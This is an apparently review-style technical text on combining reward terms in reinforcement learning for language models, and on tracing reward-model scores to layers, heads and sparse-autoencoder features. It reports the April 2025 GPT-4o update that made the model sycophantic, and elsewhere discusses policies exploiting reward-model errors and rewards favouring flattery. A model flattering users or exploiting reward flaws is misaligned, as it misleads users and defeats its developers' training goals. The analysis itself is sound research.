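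In a mathematics task, the rewards were 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model scored 29.8% before this training, 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. GDPO thus kept accuracy about the same while reducing the share of overlong answers from 91.5% to 6.5%. With larger models, the gaps between the two methods were smaller, and GRPO was slightly more accurate on some tests.

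### Weights, easy rewards and conditions

Even when the rewards have equal spread within each group, their weights don't reliably control the outcome of a whole training run. In the mathematics task, the policy learned to meet the length limit within about 100 steps under both algorithms, and its accuracy dropped during that time. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. A policy can maximise an easy reward even under weak pressure, so halving the weight may change how fast the policy learns the behaviour but leave the end result almost the same.

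Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. It raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight of the conditional reward steadily relaxed the length limit, as expected.

The four-response example shows why conditioning a reward can do what changing its weight can't. If only correct answers earn the 2 points for length, the length reward becomes (0, 2, 0, 0). GRPO's advantages are then (0, 1.63, −0.82, −0.82), so the long wrong answer no longer has a positive advantage. But this makes attribution harder. The length term now depends on correctness, so part of the pressure logged under "length" is pressure to be correct.

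### CorrGRPO: changing only the denominator

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, leave the summed reward alone and change what GRPO divides it by. Their concern is that the term with the widest spread determines the denominator. In their example of three rewards, one term supplies 91.1% of the variance of the sum, so the strong correlation of 0.98 between the other two hardly affects it. CorrGRPO works as follows:

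1. Add up the weighted terms and subtract the group's mean, as in GRPO.
2. Compute the correlation between every pair of terms, counting each varying term's correlation with itself as 1 and setting the entries of constant terms to 0.
3. Add up all the entries of this table and divide the centred total by the square root of the sum.

In the four-response example, correctness and length are uncorrelated, so the entries sum to 2. Dividing (−0.5, 1.5, −1.5, 0.5) by the square root of 2, about 1.41, gives (−0.35, 1.06, −1.06, 0.35). If two terms are exact duplicates, the entries sum to 4 and the denominator is 2, so the duplicate doesn't double the advantage.

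| Length reward | GRPO | GDPO, before batch scaling | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 0, 2) | (−0.45, 1.34, −1.34, 0.45) | (0, 2, −2, 0) | (−0.35, 1.06, −1.06, 0.35) |
| (2, 2, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (2, 2, −2, −2) | (0.75, 0.75, −0.75, −0.75) |
| (0, 0, 2, 2) | (−1, −1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (−500, −500, 500, 500) |

The last entry is an extreme case in which the two terms are perfectly opposed, so the correlations sum to zero and only the safety constant keeps the denominator above zero. Hu and colleagues' published code adds one millionth under the square root, which makes the denominator 0.001. In GRPO the numerator and denominator shrink together, but in CorrGRPO the numerator stays at half a point because the two terms have different spreads. A cap on gradient size, common in language model training, would limit the damage, but this one prompt could still dominate its batch.

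For any one prompt, CorrGRPO's advantages are GRPO's multiplied by a positive number, so the reward gradient for that prompt keeps its direction, as Hu and colleagues prove. CorrGRPO changes how much each prompt counts, and therefore the balance of reward terms over the batch, but not how much each term contributes relative to the others within a group. It also loses GRPO's convenient invariance to reward scale, so multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies CorrGRPO's advantages by 10.

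Hu and colleagues tested CorrGRPO on coding, tool calling and resistance to malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. The coding reward had seven terms, including whether the program ran, whether it passed all tests and how fast it was. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average pass rate over four benchmarks was 51.5% for CorrGRPO, 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO. In tool calling, a model of the same size got 67.6% of test calls completely right with CorrGRPO and 63.4% with GRPO, a difference of only about three answers on the 80-example test split. CorrGRPO also improved most results on the security tests, some by a large amount. Replacing GDPO's final batch scaling with the correlation-based version lowered its average coding pass rate from 48.9% to 48.2%.

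With a single reward term, CorrGRPO's denominator is 1, so it is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. The main experiments don't include this simpler variant, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from the correlations and how much from dropping that division.

### When equal influence is a mistake

A term may vary little because it contains little information. Suppose a fourth term in the example is a style score from an unreliable judge, which happens to be (0.01, −0.01, −0.01, 0.01) for these responses. Under GRPO it changes each total by 0.01. GDPO rescales it to (1, −1, −1, 1), and the sum of all terms becomes (1, 1, −3, 1). The noise now gives the long wrong answer as large an advantage as the long correct one.

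Such noise averages out over many samples, but it makes each gradient estimate less reliable. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that when an algorithm divides by a reward's standard deviation, the minimum error from noise is inversely proportional to the reward's variance. The noise also takes up part of the fixed total scale. With two informative terms and one noisy one, all uncorrelated, the batch scaling makes the informative terms about 18% smaller than they would be without the noisy one.

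GDPO can also give rare failures too much weight. If 15 of 16 responses to a prompt satisfy a yes-or-no reward, GDPO gives the one failure a normalised value of −3.87 for that term, whether the developer set the reward at 1 point or 0.01. A value this large may suit a safety violation, but it is excessive for a missing full stop.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning runs, reports that four variants of GDPO all failed to beat a baseline in which secondary rewards depended on correctness. It concludes that giving every term equal spread diluted the correctness signal. The evidence is weak because one run was unstable, another ran out of memory, and the logs don't amount to a controlled comparison. But it agrees with NVIDIA's finding that making rewards conditional on correctness works better than weighting them.

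Before equalising terms, a developer can check how much of each term's spread reflects real differences between responses. If a judge's scores vary between runs, scoring the same responses twice shows how much of the spread is noise. A deterministic reward model needs a different check, such as comparing its small score differences with fresh human judgements.

### What to log during training

The balance between terms shifts as the policy learns. *SAW* (2026) tracks a correctness reward and a format reward during training and finds that the relative variation in correctness falls to nearly zero early on, while format continues to vary for most of the run. Four quantities are worth recording at regular intervals:

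| Quantity | How to compute it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of each weighted term | $\sigma_k$ within each group, plus the proportion of groups where it is zero | Terms that exert no pressure or dominate the total |
| Correlations between terms | $\rho_{kl}$ within each group | Terms that duplicate or oppose each other |
| Share of the reward variance | $\text{Cov}(c_k, R)/\sigma_R^2$ | How far each term determines the ranking of responses |
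| Share of the gradient | $g_k \cdot g / \lVert g \rVert^2$, where $g_k$ is the gradient from term $k$ and $g$ their sum | How far each term determines the change in the weights |

The first three need only the reward scores, so they add almost no compute. The fourth requires one extra backward pass per reward term, and the previous section's precautions about clipping and sampling noise apply to it. A developer might run these passes every 50 steps.

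In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) train a policy without giving it correct answers. They use two reward terms, based on how many of the policy's sampled answers agree and how confident it is in its tokens. As a substitute for the fourth quantity that takes less compute, they calculate each term's gradient with respect to the tokens' log-probabilities rather than the model's weights. The confidence term's gradient was 10 to 20 times as large as the agreement term's when they added the terms before normalising, but the two were similar when they normalised each term first.

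This probe is less informative than it seems. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's log-probability is essentially the term's part of the advantage, so its overall size mostly reflects the term's spread. Dividing each term by its spread therefore makes the two gradients similar in size almost by construction. A term of pure noise would look as strong as a useful one, even though its expected effect on the weights is zero. The comparison of the trained policies is better evidence, because only the order of normalisation differed. After 280 steps, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 67.2% with separate normalisation and 46.5% without.

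Correlations between rewards can also change during training while the reward functions stay the same. Hu and colleagues trained a model with one reward for code that runs and one for code that passes all tests. The share of programs that ran levelled off at 92% to 96%, while the share that passed rose from about 36% to 54%. The correlation between the rewards rose overall, so they increasingly reinforced the same programs. Their formula for this case gives a correlation of 0.19 in a group where 94% of programs run and 36% pass, and 0.27 once 54% pass.

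The KL penalty belongs in the same log. In PPO-based RLHF it is one more reward term with its own spread and correlations. In GRPO it is not part of the advantage, but an extra backward pass on the penalty alone gives its gradient. Joarder and colleagues leave it out of their split, so their figures describe only the balance between the two rewards. The penalty exerts no pressure at the first step, when the policy is identical to the reference model, and the pressure grows as the policy moves away from that model.

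GRPO's normalisation also changes how strict the penalty is. Dividing the rewards by $\sigma_R$ but leaving the penalty alone gives the same update direction as keeping the raw rewards and multiplying $\beta$ by $\sigma_R$. In the four-response example, the opposed length reward lowers $\sigma_R$ from 1.12 to 0.5, which makes the penalty less than half as strong relative to the raw rewards on the prompt where the terms conflict.

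A developer can also log a behaviour that the reward doesn't measure by adding a term for it with a weight of zero. For example, a zero-weight rating of how much each response flatters the user would not affect training, but its covariance with each term that does would show which terms tend to give higher scores to flattery.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the effect and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

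According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes together may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. It believed that they had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check, and it noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

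The post also explains why the company released the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests for release measured sycophancy.

OpenAI did not disclose the reward signals' weights, variances or correlations, the algorithm that combined them, or which signal was primary. It also did not report any gradient measurements or a comparison with a model retrained without the thumbs-up reward. The explanation is an informed judgement by people who could see the training data, and outsiders can't check it.

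"Weakened" could describe at least two mechanisms. If the algorithm normalises the total reward, adding a term reduces the primary signal's part of the advantage even when the new term has nothing to do with sycophancy. An uncorrelated term with the same spread as the primary signal would reduce it by 29%, with no change to the primary signal's weight. Raising that weight would restore the primary signal's influence. Alternatively, the feedback reward may have scored agreeable answers higher where the primary signal scored them lower. It would keep doing so after the weight was raised, so OpenAI would have to correct or remove it. The correlation between the two signals, measured over responses to the same prompts, would have helped to distinguish these cases. Retraining without the feedback reward would have tested whether the shift could happen without it, since the changes to memory and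 data are also possible causes.

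## Tracing a reward score to layers inside the reward model

A learned reward model outputs one score, with no separate terms for a developer to log. But each layer adds to a running sum, and the head computes the score from the total. Researchers can therefore divide the score among the layers, then check the result by changing one layer at a time. In published tests, the layers that contribute most to the sum are often not the ones that change the score most when altered.

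### The residual stream and the linear head

Reward models are usually transformers, networks that keep a vector called the *residual stream* for each token. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token. Each layer then adds to the vector twice. First, an attention sublayer adds information gathered from earlier tokens. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) reads the updated vector at a single token position and adds its output. Because layers only add to the stream, a layer can cancel earlier content only by adding its negative.

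In a model with $L$ layers, numbered from 0, the stream at the last token ends as

$$h = e + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} \big(a_\ell + m_\ell\big)$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $a_\ell$ the output of the attention sublayer in layer $\ell$ and $m_\ell$ the output of its MLP. Leaving normalisation aside for the moment, the head computes $r = w \cdot h + b$, with $w$ the reward direction and $b$ a constant. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

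$$r = w\cdot e + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} \big(w\cdot a_\ell + w\cdot m_\ell\big) + b$$

Every term is a single number in reward points. A model with 32 layers has 64 sublayer contributions and one for the embedding. Even a large output contributes nothing if it is at right angles to the reward direction.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) introduces an open-source library that applies this split to reward models. Earlier tools for studying language models project internal states onto word predictions, which a reward model doesn't make.

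### How normalisation complicates the split

Most transformers normalise the stream before the head reads it. Llama models, for example, divide $h$ by its root-mean-square size, here called $\nu$, and multiply each entry by a learned constant. The constants can be merged into the reward direction, giving a new vector $\tilde w$. The size $\nu$ can't, because it depends on the whole stream and therefore on the response:

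$$r = \frac{1}{\nu}\Big(\tilde w\cdot e + \sum_\ell \big(\tilde w\cdot a_\ell + \tilde w\cdot m_\ell\big)\Big) + b$$

The split is exact for one response if $\nu$ keeps the value it had when the model scored that response. A component's contribution can differ between two responses even if its output is the same for both.

Suppose component A contributes 6 before normalisation for both of two responses, while component B contributes 0 for the first and 3 for the second. If $\nu$ is 2 for the first response and 3 for the second, both score 3 (taking $b$ as zero). But A's contribution after normalisation falls from 3 to 2, because other activity in the stream has made $\nu$ larger.

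A researcher can separate this effect by using one fixed value $\kappa$ in place of $1/\nu$ for every response and treating the remainder as a part of its own. With $\kappa$ at 5/12, the average of 1/2 and 1/3, the example becomes:

| Part | First response | Second response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Component B | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Normalisation | 0.5 | −0.75 | −1.25 |
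| Score | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The parts still add up exactly, and A no longer appears to distinguish the responses. The sizes of the other entries depend on $\kappa$, which is chosen by convention.

Nadaf omits the normalisation from the projections but keeps it when the model computes actual rewards. The paper also describes a check that the contributions sum to the model's reward to floating-point precision. Contributions computed without the normalisation generally can't sum to that reward, so the published figures are best read as unnormalised projections rather than exact shares of the score.

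### Working through a preference pair

With a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the reward model on both responses and store the output of every sublayer.
2. Project the running sum after each layer onto the reward direction, and subtract the rejected response's value from the preferred one's. The result shows how the gap between the two develops from layer to layer.
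3. Project each sublayer's output separately, subtract in the same way, and rank the sublayers by the size of the difference. This is *direct attribution*.
4. Run the model on the preferred response again, replacing one sublayer's output with its output on the rejected response. Let all later layers recompute, and record how far the score falls. Repeat for each sublayer.

The last step is *activation patching*. Replacing a component's activations on the preferred response with those from the rejected response tests whether the component is necessary for the high score. The reverse swap tests whether it is sufficient to raise the low score. A researcher can also set the component's output to zero, which needs no second response but puts the network into a state it may never reach in normal use.

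### Direct attribution, gradients and patching

Let $F(u)$ be the score as a function of one component's output $u$, with everything after that component recomputed. Let $u_p$ and $u_r$ be the component's outputs on the preferred and rejected responses. Patching measures $F(u_p) - F(u_r)$. Direct attribution measures only $\tilde w \cdot (u_p - u_r)/\nu$, the difference in what the component adds directly to the final sum, and misses the component's effects through later layers.

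Gradient times activation, also known as attribution patching, estimates the patching result from a slope:

$$F(u_p) - F(u_r) \approx \nabla F(u_p)\cdot(u_p - u_r)$$

One backward pass through the reward model gives this slope for every component at once.

A small example shows how the methods differ. Component A adds 1 to the score for the preferred response and 0 for the rejected one. A later component, B, reads A's output and adds four times that output to the score, up to 2. The preferred response therefore scores 1 + 2 = 3 and the rejected one 0.

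| Method | A | B | Sum | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 forward passes |
| Gradient at the preferred response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient at the rejected response | 5 | 2 | 7 | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Patching into the preferred response | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 forward, plus 1 for each component |

Direct attribution ranks B first, but patching ranks A first because B has nothing to amplify once A's signal is gone. The patching effects add up to 5, more than the gap of 3, because A's influence through B counts towards both, so they are not shares of the score. The gradient gives A 1 instead of 3 at the preferred response, where B has reached its maximum and a small change in A wouldn't affect it. At the rejected response, B is still rising steeply and the gradient gives A 5.

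How much these errors matter in large networks depends on what the gradient estimate is used for. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares the estimate with full patching in Llama-3.1-70B, a language model. The two methods agreed closely on effect sizes and on which attention heads had large effects, but less closely on the full ranking. The gradient estimate is therefore a reasonable way to choose components for patching, at least in that language model. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to the estimate.

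Patching every component is slow. Nadaf reports that, for an 8-billion-parameter reward model on one A100 GPU, direct attribution takes about 10 seconds per pair, while patching all 64 sublayers takes about 30 minutes. At that rate, patching 695 pairs would take two weeks per model.

### The reward-lens results

Nadaf tested two public reward models with 32 layers each. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B has a single reward direction. ArmoRM has 19 objectives and a gating network that weights them according to the prompt. For each model, Nadaf used about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench, a standard test set: 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

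In Skywork, the gap between preferred and rejected responses reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network, and this depth differed little between the four qualities. In ArmoRM, the gap reached half its final size earlier, at 64% to 78% on average, and the depth varied much more from pair to pair.

Direct attribution identified the late MLPs as large contributors to the reward score. The last one, MLP 31, was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every combination of model and quality listed. In Skywork, MLPs 30 and 29 usually came next. Skywork's ten leading components were nearly the same for all four qualities, so a late MLP's contribution to the score is weak evidence of which quality the model rewarded.

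For the causal test, Nadaf took the first pair for helpfulness, correctness and safety, patched all 64 sublayers, and compared the resulting ranking with the one from direct attribution. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings had the same order, 0 that they were unrelated, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
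| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | 0.125 | 0.075 | −0.027 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the largest attributions were 5.60 for MLP 31, 1.90 for MLP 30 and 0.91 for MLP 29. Patching these late MLPs had almost no effect. The largest patching effects were 30.31 for MLP 0, 11.53 for MLP 1 and 6.09 for the attention sublayer in layer 0. On the correctness pair, attention sublayers in layers 9, 11 and 14 had the largest patching effects.

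Nadaf attributes this to redundancy in the residual stream, where other paths compensate for the loss of a late MLP but nothing can replace the early layers. Nadaf recommends direct attribution for exploration and patching for causal claims.

### How far to trust the comparison

The evidence is thin because the paper is a preprint by a single author and each correlation comes from one pair. Three of the p-values are below 0.05, but all of them are calculated with the 64 sublayers as the sample, so they don't show whether other pairs would give the same result. Nadaf acknowledges the single-pair limitation but considers the main conclusion robust because it holds across six combinations of model and quality. The *reward-lens* project page describes the correlations as "never positive". That is true of the two means, but two ArmoRM pairs have positive correlations.

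The near-zero effect of the last MLP, MLP 31, also needs a different explanation, because only the normalisation and the head come after it and no later layer can compensate for a change in its output. Replacing its output at the last token of one response with its output at the last token of the other should change the score by about its direct attribution, 5.60, apart from any effect of the normalisation.

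The likely cause is how the library handles responses of different lengths. It copies activations position by position and stops at the end of the shorter text. If the preferred response is longer, its last token keeps its original activations. The head reads only that token, so patching MLP 31 cannot change the score. Patches to other late layers would also have less effect, because few layers remain to carry a change from earlier tokens to the last one. If the rejected response is longer, the preferred response's last token receives activations from the middle of the rejected one. At least part of the negative correlation may therefore come from how the library aligns the two texts.

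The large effects of early layers are also hard to interpret. MLP 0 processes information about individual words, and every later layer depends on it. Replacing its output for the whole response mixes one text's embeddings with features computed from another's. If the score changes, the layer was necessary for normal processing, but it need not have computed anything about quality. Replacing all the activity with that from the rejected response would give the rejected response's score, so the change would equal the gap between the two scores, which averaged 6.4 for helpfulness pairs in Skywork. A single swap that moves the score by 30 has probably put the network into a state that neither response would produce.

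Nadaf's library includes a tool that flags patched activity far outside the normal range, but the reported correlations come from the ordinary patcher. A better test would use many pairs of equal-length texts that differ in only a few words. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), summarising earlier work on patching, notes that the choice of texts, the size of the patched component and the outcome measure can all change the result.

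ArmoRM's gating network weights its objectives differently for different prompts, so the model has no single reward direction. The library uses the plain average of the 19 objectives' directions, so the attributions describe that average instead of the score ArmoRM outputs.

### Other studies of reward models and judges

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026), the closest thing to a replication, found a weak positive correlation between a component's direct attribution and the effect of disabling it. The paper studied language models prompted to judge answers, along with some reward models. The rank correlation was 0.31 across 41 judges and 0.32 for the reward models, five of which the study intervened on. A check with random components showed that an earlier estimate of 0.97 for reward models was an artefact.

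Both studies find that direct attribution is a poor guide to causal effect, but the negative correlation has not replicated. The causal effect also peaked in a different place in the judges, around layer 18 rather than in the first layers, while attribution peaked around layer 30. Mukherjee and Sitaram estimate that 82% of the effect behind biased verdicts passes through later components, as in the example above, where A acts mainly through B. Direct attribution can't detect this indirect effect.

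In their median judge, swapping the residual stream could first flip the verdict at 58% of the network's depth, but projecting the stream onto the output did not reveal the verdict until 91%. Skywork's preference, which becomes visible at 90% depth, may likewise exist much earlier in a form that projecting onto the reward direction doesn't reveal.

Some components do have specific effects. When Mukherjee and Sitaram disabled the attention heads most responsible for favouring an answer because of its position, that bias fell by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% when they disabled random heads. They also describe concurrent work by Feldhus and colleagues, who traced judges' scores to a small network of MLPs in the middle and late layers.

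*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues) found that five high-quality reward models still had biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence. To find the parts of reward models behind such biases, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida searched two small reward models for neurons whose activity correlates with surface features such as length, exclamation marks and bold text (*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, 2026). Most of these neurons were in early layers. They then fixed the selected neurons, which made up 1.7% of the neurons in one model and less than 0.1% in the other, at their median activity.

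The edits changed overall accuracy on RewardBench by less than 0.2 percentage points. To see how they affected a policy, Shinoda and colleagues used the edited models to label preference pairs for DPO. Training Gemma-2-9B on labels from the unedited version of one model, GRM, raised its average response length from 1,323 to 1,538. Labels from the edited version raised it to 1,511, so the edit removed about an eighth of the increase. Either much of GRM's preference for length depends on other neurons, or longer responses are often better for other reasons. Shinoda and colleagues chose the neurons by correlation, which shows where the network represents length but not how length affects the score.

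Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, proposes to use such analysis during reward model training. The hypothesis is that reward models develop separate circuits, or groups of cooperating neurons, for rare kinds of input. These circuits receive little training, so a policy can exploit their errors. The proposed method works as follows:

1. Find neurons whose average activity differs between common and rare inputs.
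2. Group neurons that are active together on rare inputs, and confirm their effect on the score by patching.
3. Rate each circuit's vulnerability by how consistently it responds to similar inputs, how sensitive the score is to small changes in its activity, and how many rare inputs activate it.
4. Retrain the reward model with extra examples that activate the weak circuits and a penalty on the variance of their activity.

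The paper is a position paper with no experiments. It writes the score as a weighted sum of circuit activities plus a remainder. The remainder can absorb anything, so the equation holds for any choice of circuits. The paper describes high consistency as a weakness, but it counts as a strength in the vulnerability formula. The variance penalty could also do harm, because a circuit with the same activity on every rare input can't help tell good responses from bad ones.

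### From layers to the policy's update

A split of the score becomes a statement about optimisation pressure when it enters the covariance formula. Let $p_k = \tilde w \cdot u_k$ be the projection of component $k$'s output $u_k$ before normalisation, and $P$ the sum of these projections over all sublayers and the embedding. With a fixed $\kappa$, the parts of the reward are

$$c_k = \kappa\, p_k, \qquad c_{\text{norm}} = \Big(\frac{1}{\nu} - \kappa\Big) P$$

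They add up to $r - b$, and each part's gradient $g_k$ is its covariance with $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, as before.

A researcher would sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy, run the reward model once on each, and store the contributions. A 32-layer model has 66 parts: 64 sublayers, the embedding and the normalisation. Each part needs its own backward pass through the policy, so grouping neighbouring layers saves time.

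If every response ends with the same end marker, the embedding at the last token is always identical, so it exerts no pressure when $\kappa$ is fixed.

The gradients of the parts inherit the weakness of direct attribution. In the example with A and B, most of the pressure would count towards B, although B only amplifies A's signal. Patching gives a causal counterpart. Let $r_{-k}$ be the score when component $k$ is held at its average output. The resulting change in the policy gradient is

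$$g - g_{-k} = \text{Cov}\big(r - r_{-k},\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big)$$

where $g$ and $g_{-k}$ are the gradients under the original and edited reward models. Here too the changes for different components don't add up to the total. The method needs an extra run of the reward model for every component and response, or 1,024 runs for 64 sublayers and 16 responses. Holding an early layer at its average could break the reward model altogether, so a researcher should first check that the edited model still ranks ordinary pairs sensibly.

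None of the reward model studies described above computes either covariance. Shinoda and colleagues come closest by training policies on labels from edited reward models, but DPO uses those labels only to determine which response in a pair is preferred. Nadaf proposes, as future work, editing the reward direction and testing whether a policy trained on the edited model changes accordingly. The late MLPs lead in direct attribution on RewardBench pairs, but a policy's own responses to a prompt may differ from each other in other ways, so different layers could separate them.

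## Whether the parts of a reward model have clear meanings

The contributions of a reward model's parts can add up exactly to its score without showing what the model rewards. For example, knowing that the last MLP contributed 5.6 points doesn't show whether the model was rewarding accuracy, length or flattery. To conclude that training pushed a policy towards flattery, a researcher needs a part of the reward model that responds to flattery and to little else.

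Layers rarely meet that condition. In Skywork, the ten components with the largest direct attributions are nearly the same for all four qualities that Nadaf tested. In ArmoRM, the top ten differ more between qualities, but the published overlap scores imply that any two qualities still share six to eight components. Each quality therefore depends on many layers, each of which contributes to several qualities.

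### Different parts, same scores

The training data may not determine what a reward model rewards. Suppose every thorough response in the preference data is also long, and every other response is short. Let each property count as 1 if a response has it and 0 if it doesn't. Three reward models could then fit the data equally well:

| Response | In training data? | 2 × thorough | 2 × long | thorough + long |
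|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough and long | Yes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thorough but short | No | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Long but not thorough | No | 0 | 2 | 1 |

All three models score the preferred response 2 points higher than the other, so they have the same loss. A small penalty on squared weights would select the last model, because 1² + 1² is less than 2², but that choice comes from the penalty and isn't evidence of what people wanted.

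The models differ once a policy writes the other two kinds of response. If all four responses have probability 1/4, the gradient on the logit of the long, careless answer is −0.25 under the first model, 0.25 under the second and 0 under the third. Training against the first model makes that answer less likely and training against the second makes it more likely, although no training example distinguishes the two models.

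A different ambiguity remains even when the weights are known. The third model's score can be described as thoroughness plus length, with two parts contributing equally, or as twice their average, with a single part contributing everything. Both descriptions give the right score for every possible response, so a researcher can't tell from the scores which is better. They have to find out which quantities the network computes separately and what happens when one of them changes.

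A part that depends only on the prompt can also have any size, because the loss does not change when the same amount is added to the reward of every answer to a prompt. Its label would describe the prompt rather than anything the model rewards in the answer.

### Labelled heads

The most direct solution is to train a reward model with a separate output, or *head*, for each named quality. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this with ArmoRM in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They froze the layers of an ordinary reward model based on Llama-3 8B and fitted 19 linear heads to its final internal state. Each head predicts a rating from a public dataset, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

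Five heads predict ratings from the HelpSteer dataset: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Another five predict ratings from UltraFeedback: instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and an overall score. Five more concern code, one predicts whether a response is safe, and the last three predict general quality ratings.

A small gating network then reads the prompt and gives each head a weight. The weights are positive and sum to 1. Before combining the heads, ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each one:

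$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} q_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, v(x,y)\big)$$

Here $q_i(x)$ is the weight of head $i$, $r_i$ its predicted rating, $v$ the predicted verbosity and $\lambda_i$ the size of the correction. The weights depend only on the prompt, so all responses to the same prompt share the same weights. Each term in the sum can therefore go into the covariance formula as a separate part of the reward, which makes ArmoRM unusually convenient for measuring optimisation pressure.

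ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model that supplied its layers. Most of the improvement came from difficult chat questions and reasoning, while its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4% to 96.9%. These results measure the accuracy of the combined score, not whether the individual heads are labelled correctly. The gating network learns whatever weights best predict overall preferences, so the combined score can be accurate even if the head called "honesty" measures something else.

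There are good reasons to doubt that the heads are separate. All 19 use the same frozen internal state, which earlier training had shaped to predict a single overall preference. Wang and colleagues report that most of the objectives correlate strongly with verbosity, which is why they added the correction. They also kept near-duplicates, such as the two helpfulness ratings, because different judges had rated them by different rules. About 200 people rated responses for HelpSteer and GPT-4 rated them for UltraFeedback, so "helpfulness" refers to two different measurements.

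The correction also changes what the labels mean. Suppose the honesty head has a $\lambda$ of 0.5 and predicts 0.8 for two responses with predicted verbosity of 0.4 and 0.8. The adjusted honesty terms are 0.6 and 0.4. In a log of ArmoRM's parts, the wordier response would appear less honest, although the scores differ only because of verbosity. Wang and colleagues chose each $\lambda$ to remove the correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback, but the adjusted scores may still correlate with verbosity among a policy's responses to one prompt.

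To test a label directly, an auditor needs pairs of responses that people rated differently on one quality and almost equally on the others. The head named for that quality should rank those pairs better than the other heads. One informal audit posted online used such pairs, but it gave heads names such as "engagement" and "depth", which are not among ArmoRM's 19 objectives, so its results can't settle whether the real labels are accurate.

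### Sparse autoencoder features

Labelled heads need ratings for every quality, and they cover only qualities that someone thought to name. A *sparse autoencoder* can be used to look for parts without labels. It is a second network, trained to reconstruct another network's internal state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The method is based on the idea that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, so a single neuron often has no clear meaning.

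For the final internal state $h$, the autoencoder gives

$$h = \sum_i z_i\, d_i + b_{\text{dec}} + \epsilon$$

where $z_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, $d_i$ its direction, $b_{\text{dec}}$ a learned constant vector and $\epsilon$ whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Taking the dot product with the reward direction $w$ splits the score:

$$r = \sum_i z_i\,(w\cdot d_i) + w\cdot b_{\text{dec}} + w\cdot\epsilon + b$$

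A feature's contribution to the score is its activity times its alignment with the reward direction. The alignment is a fixed number, so a researcher can rank every feature in the dictionary by alignment without running the reward model. Nadaf derives this split but leaves out the error term. Nadaf also proposes testing whether a few features account for most of the score, but has not yet run the experiment.

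The error term can account for much of the score, because autoencoders learn to reproduce the whole internal state, most of which may be irrelevant to the score. If the state is (10, 1) and the reward direction is (0, 1), a reconstruction of (10, 0) captures 99% of the squared length and none of the score. The split also applies only to the state that the head takes as input. For a feature in an earlier layer, $w\cdot d_i$ leaves out whatever later layers compute from it.

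#### An early study of a preference model

In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) trained autoencoders on six layers of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, with about 32,000 features per layer. They used gradients to estimate which 300 features mattered most on the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest score gaps. They then removed those features one at a time and measured the change in the score.

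Some features had simple descriptions and clear effects. Removing a feature for "I don't know" raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features penalised web addresses and repeated text. The model rewarded phrases such as "You're right" and "No problem!", though it rewarded "No problem!" only after a "Thank you". Adding such phrases to an answer raised its score.

However, the features did not fully explain these effects. Removing the five most important web address features did not raise the score of a response with a link to that of a response without one. Removing features for famous names and films changed the score, but rewriting prompts around them did not have the expected result. The autoencoders for later layers also reproduced the internal state poorly.

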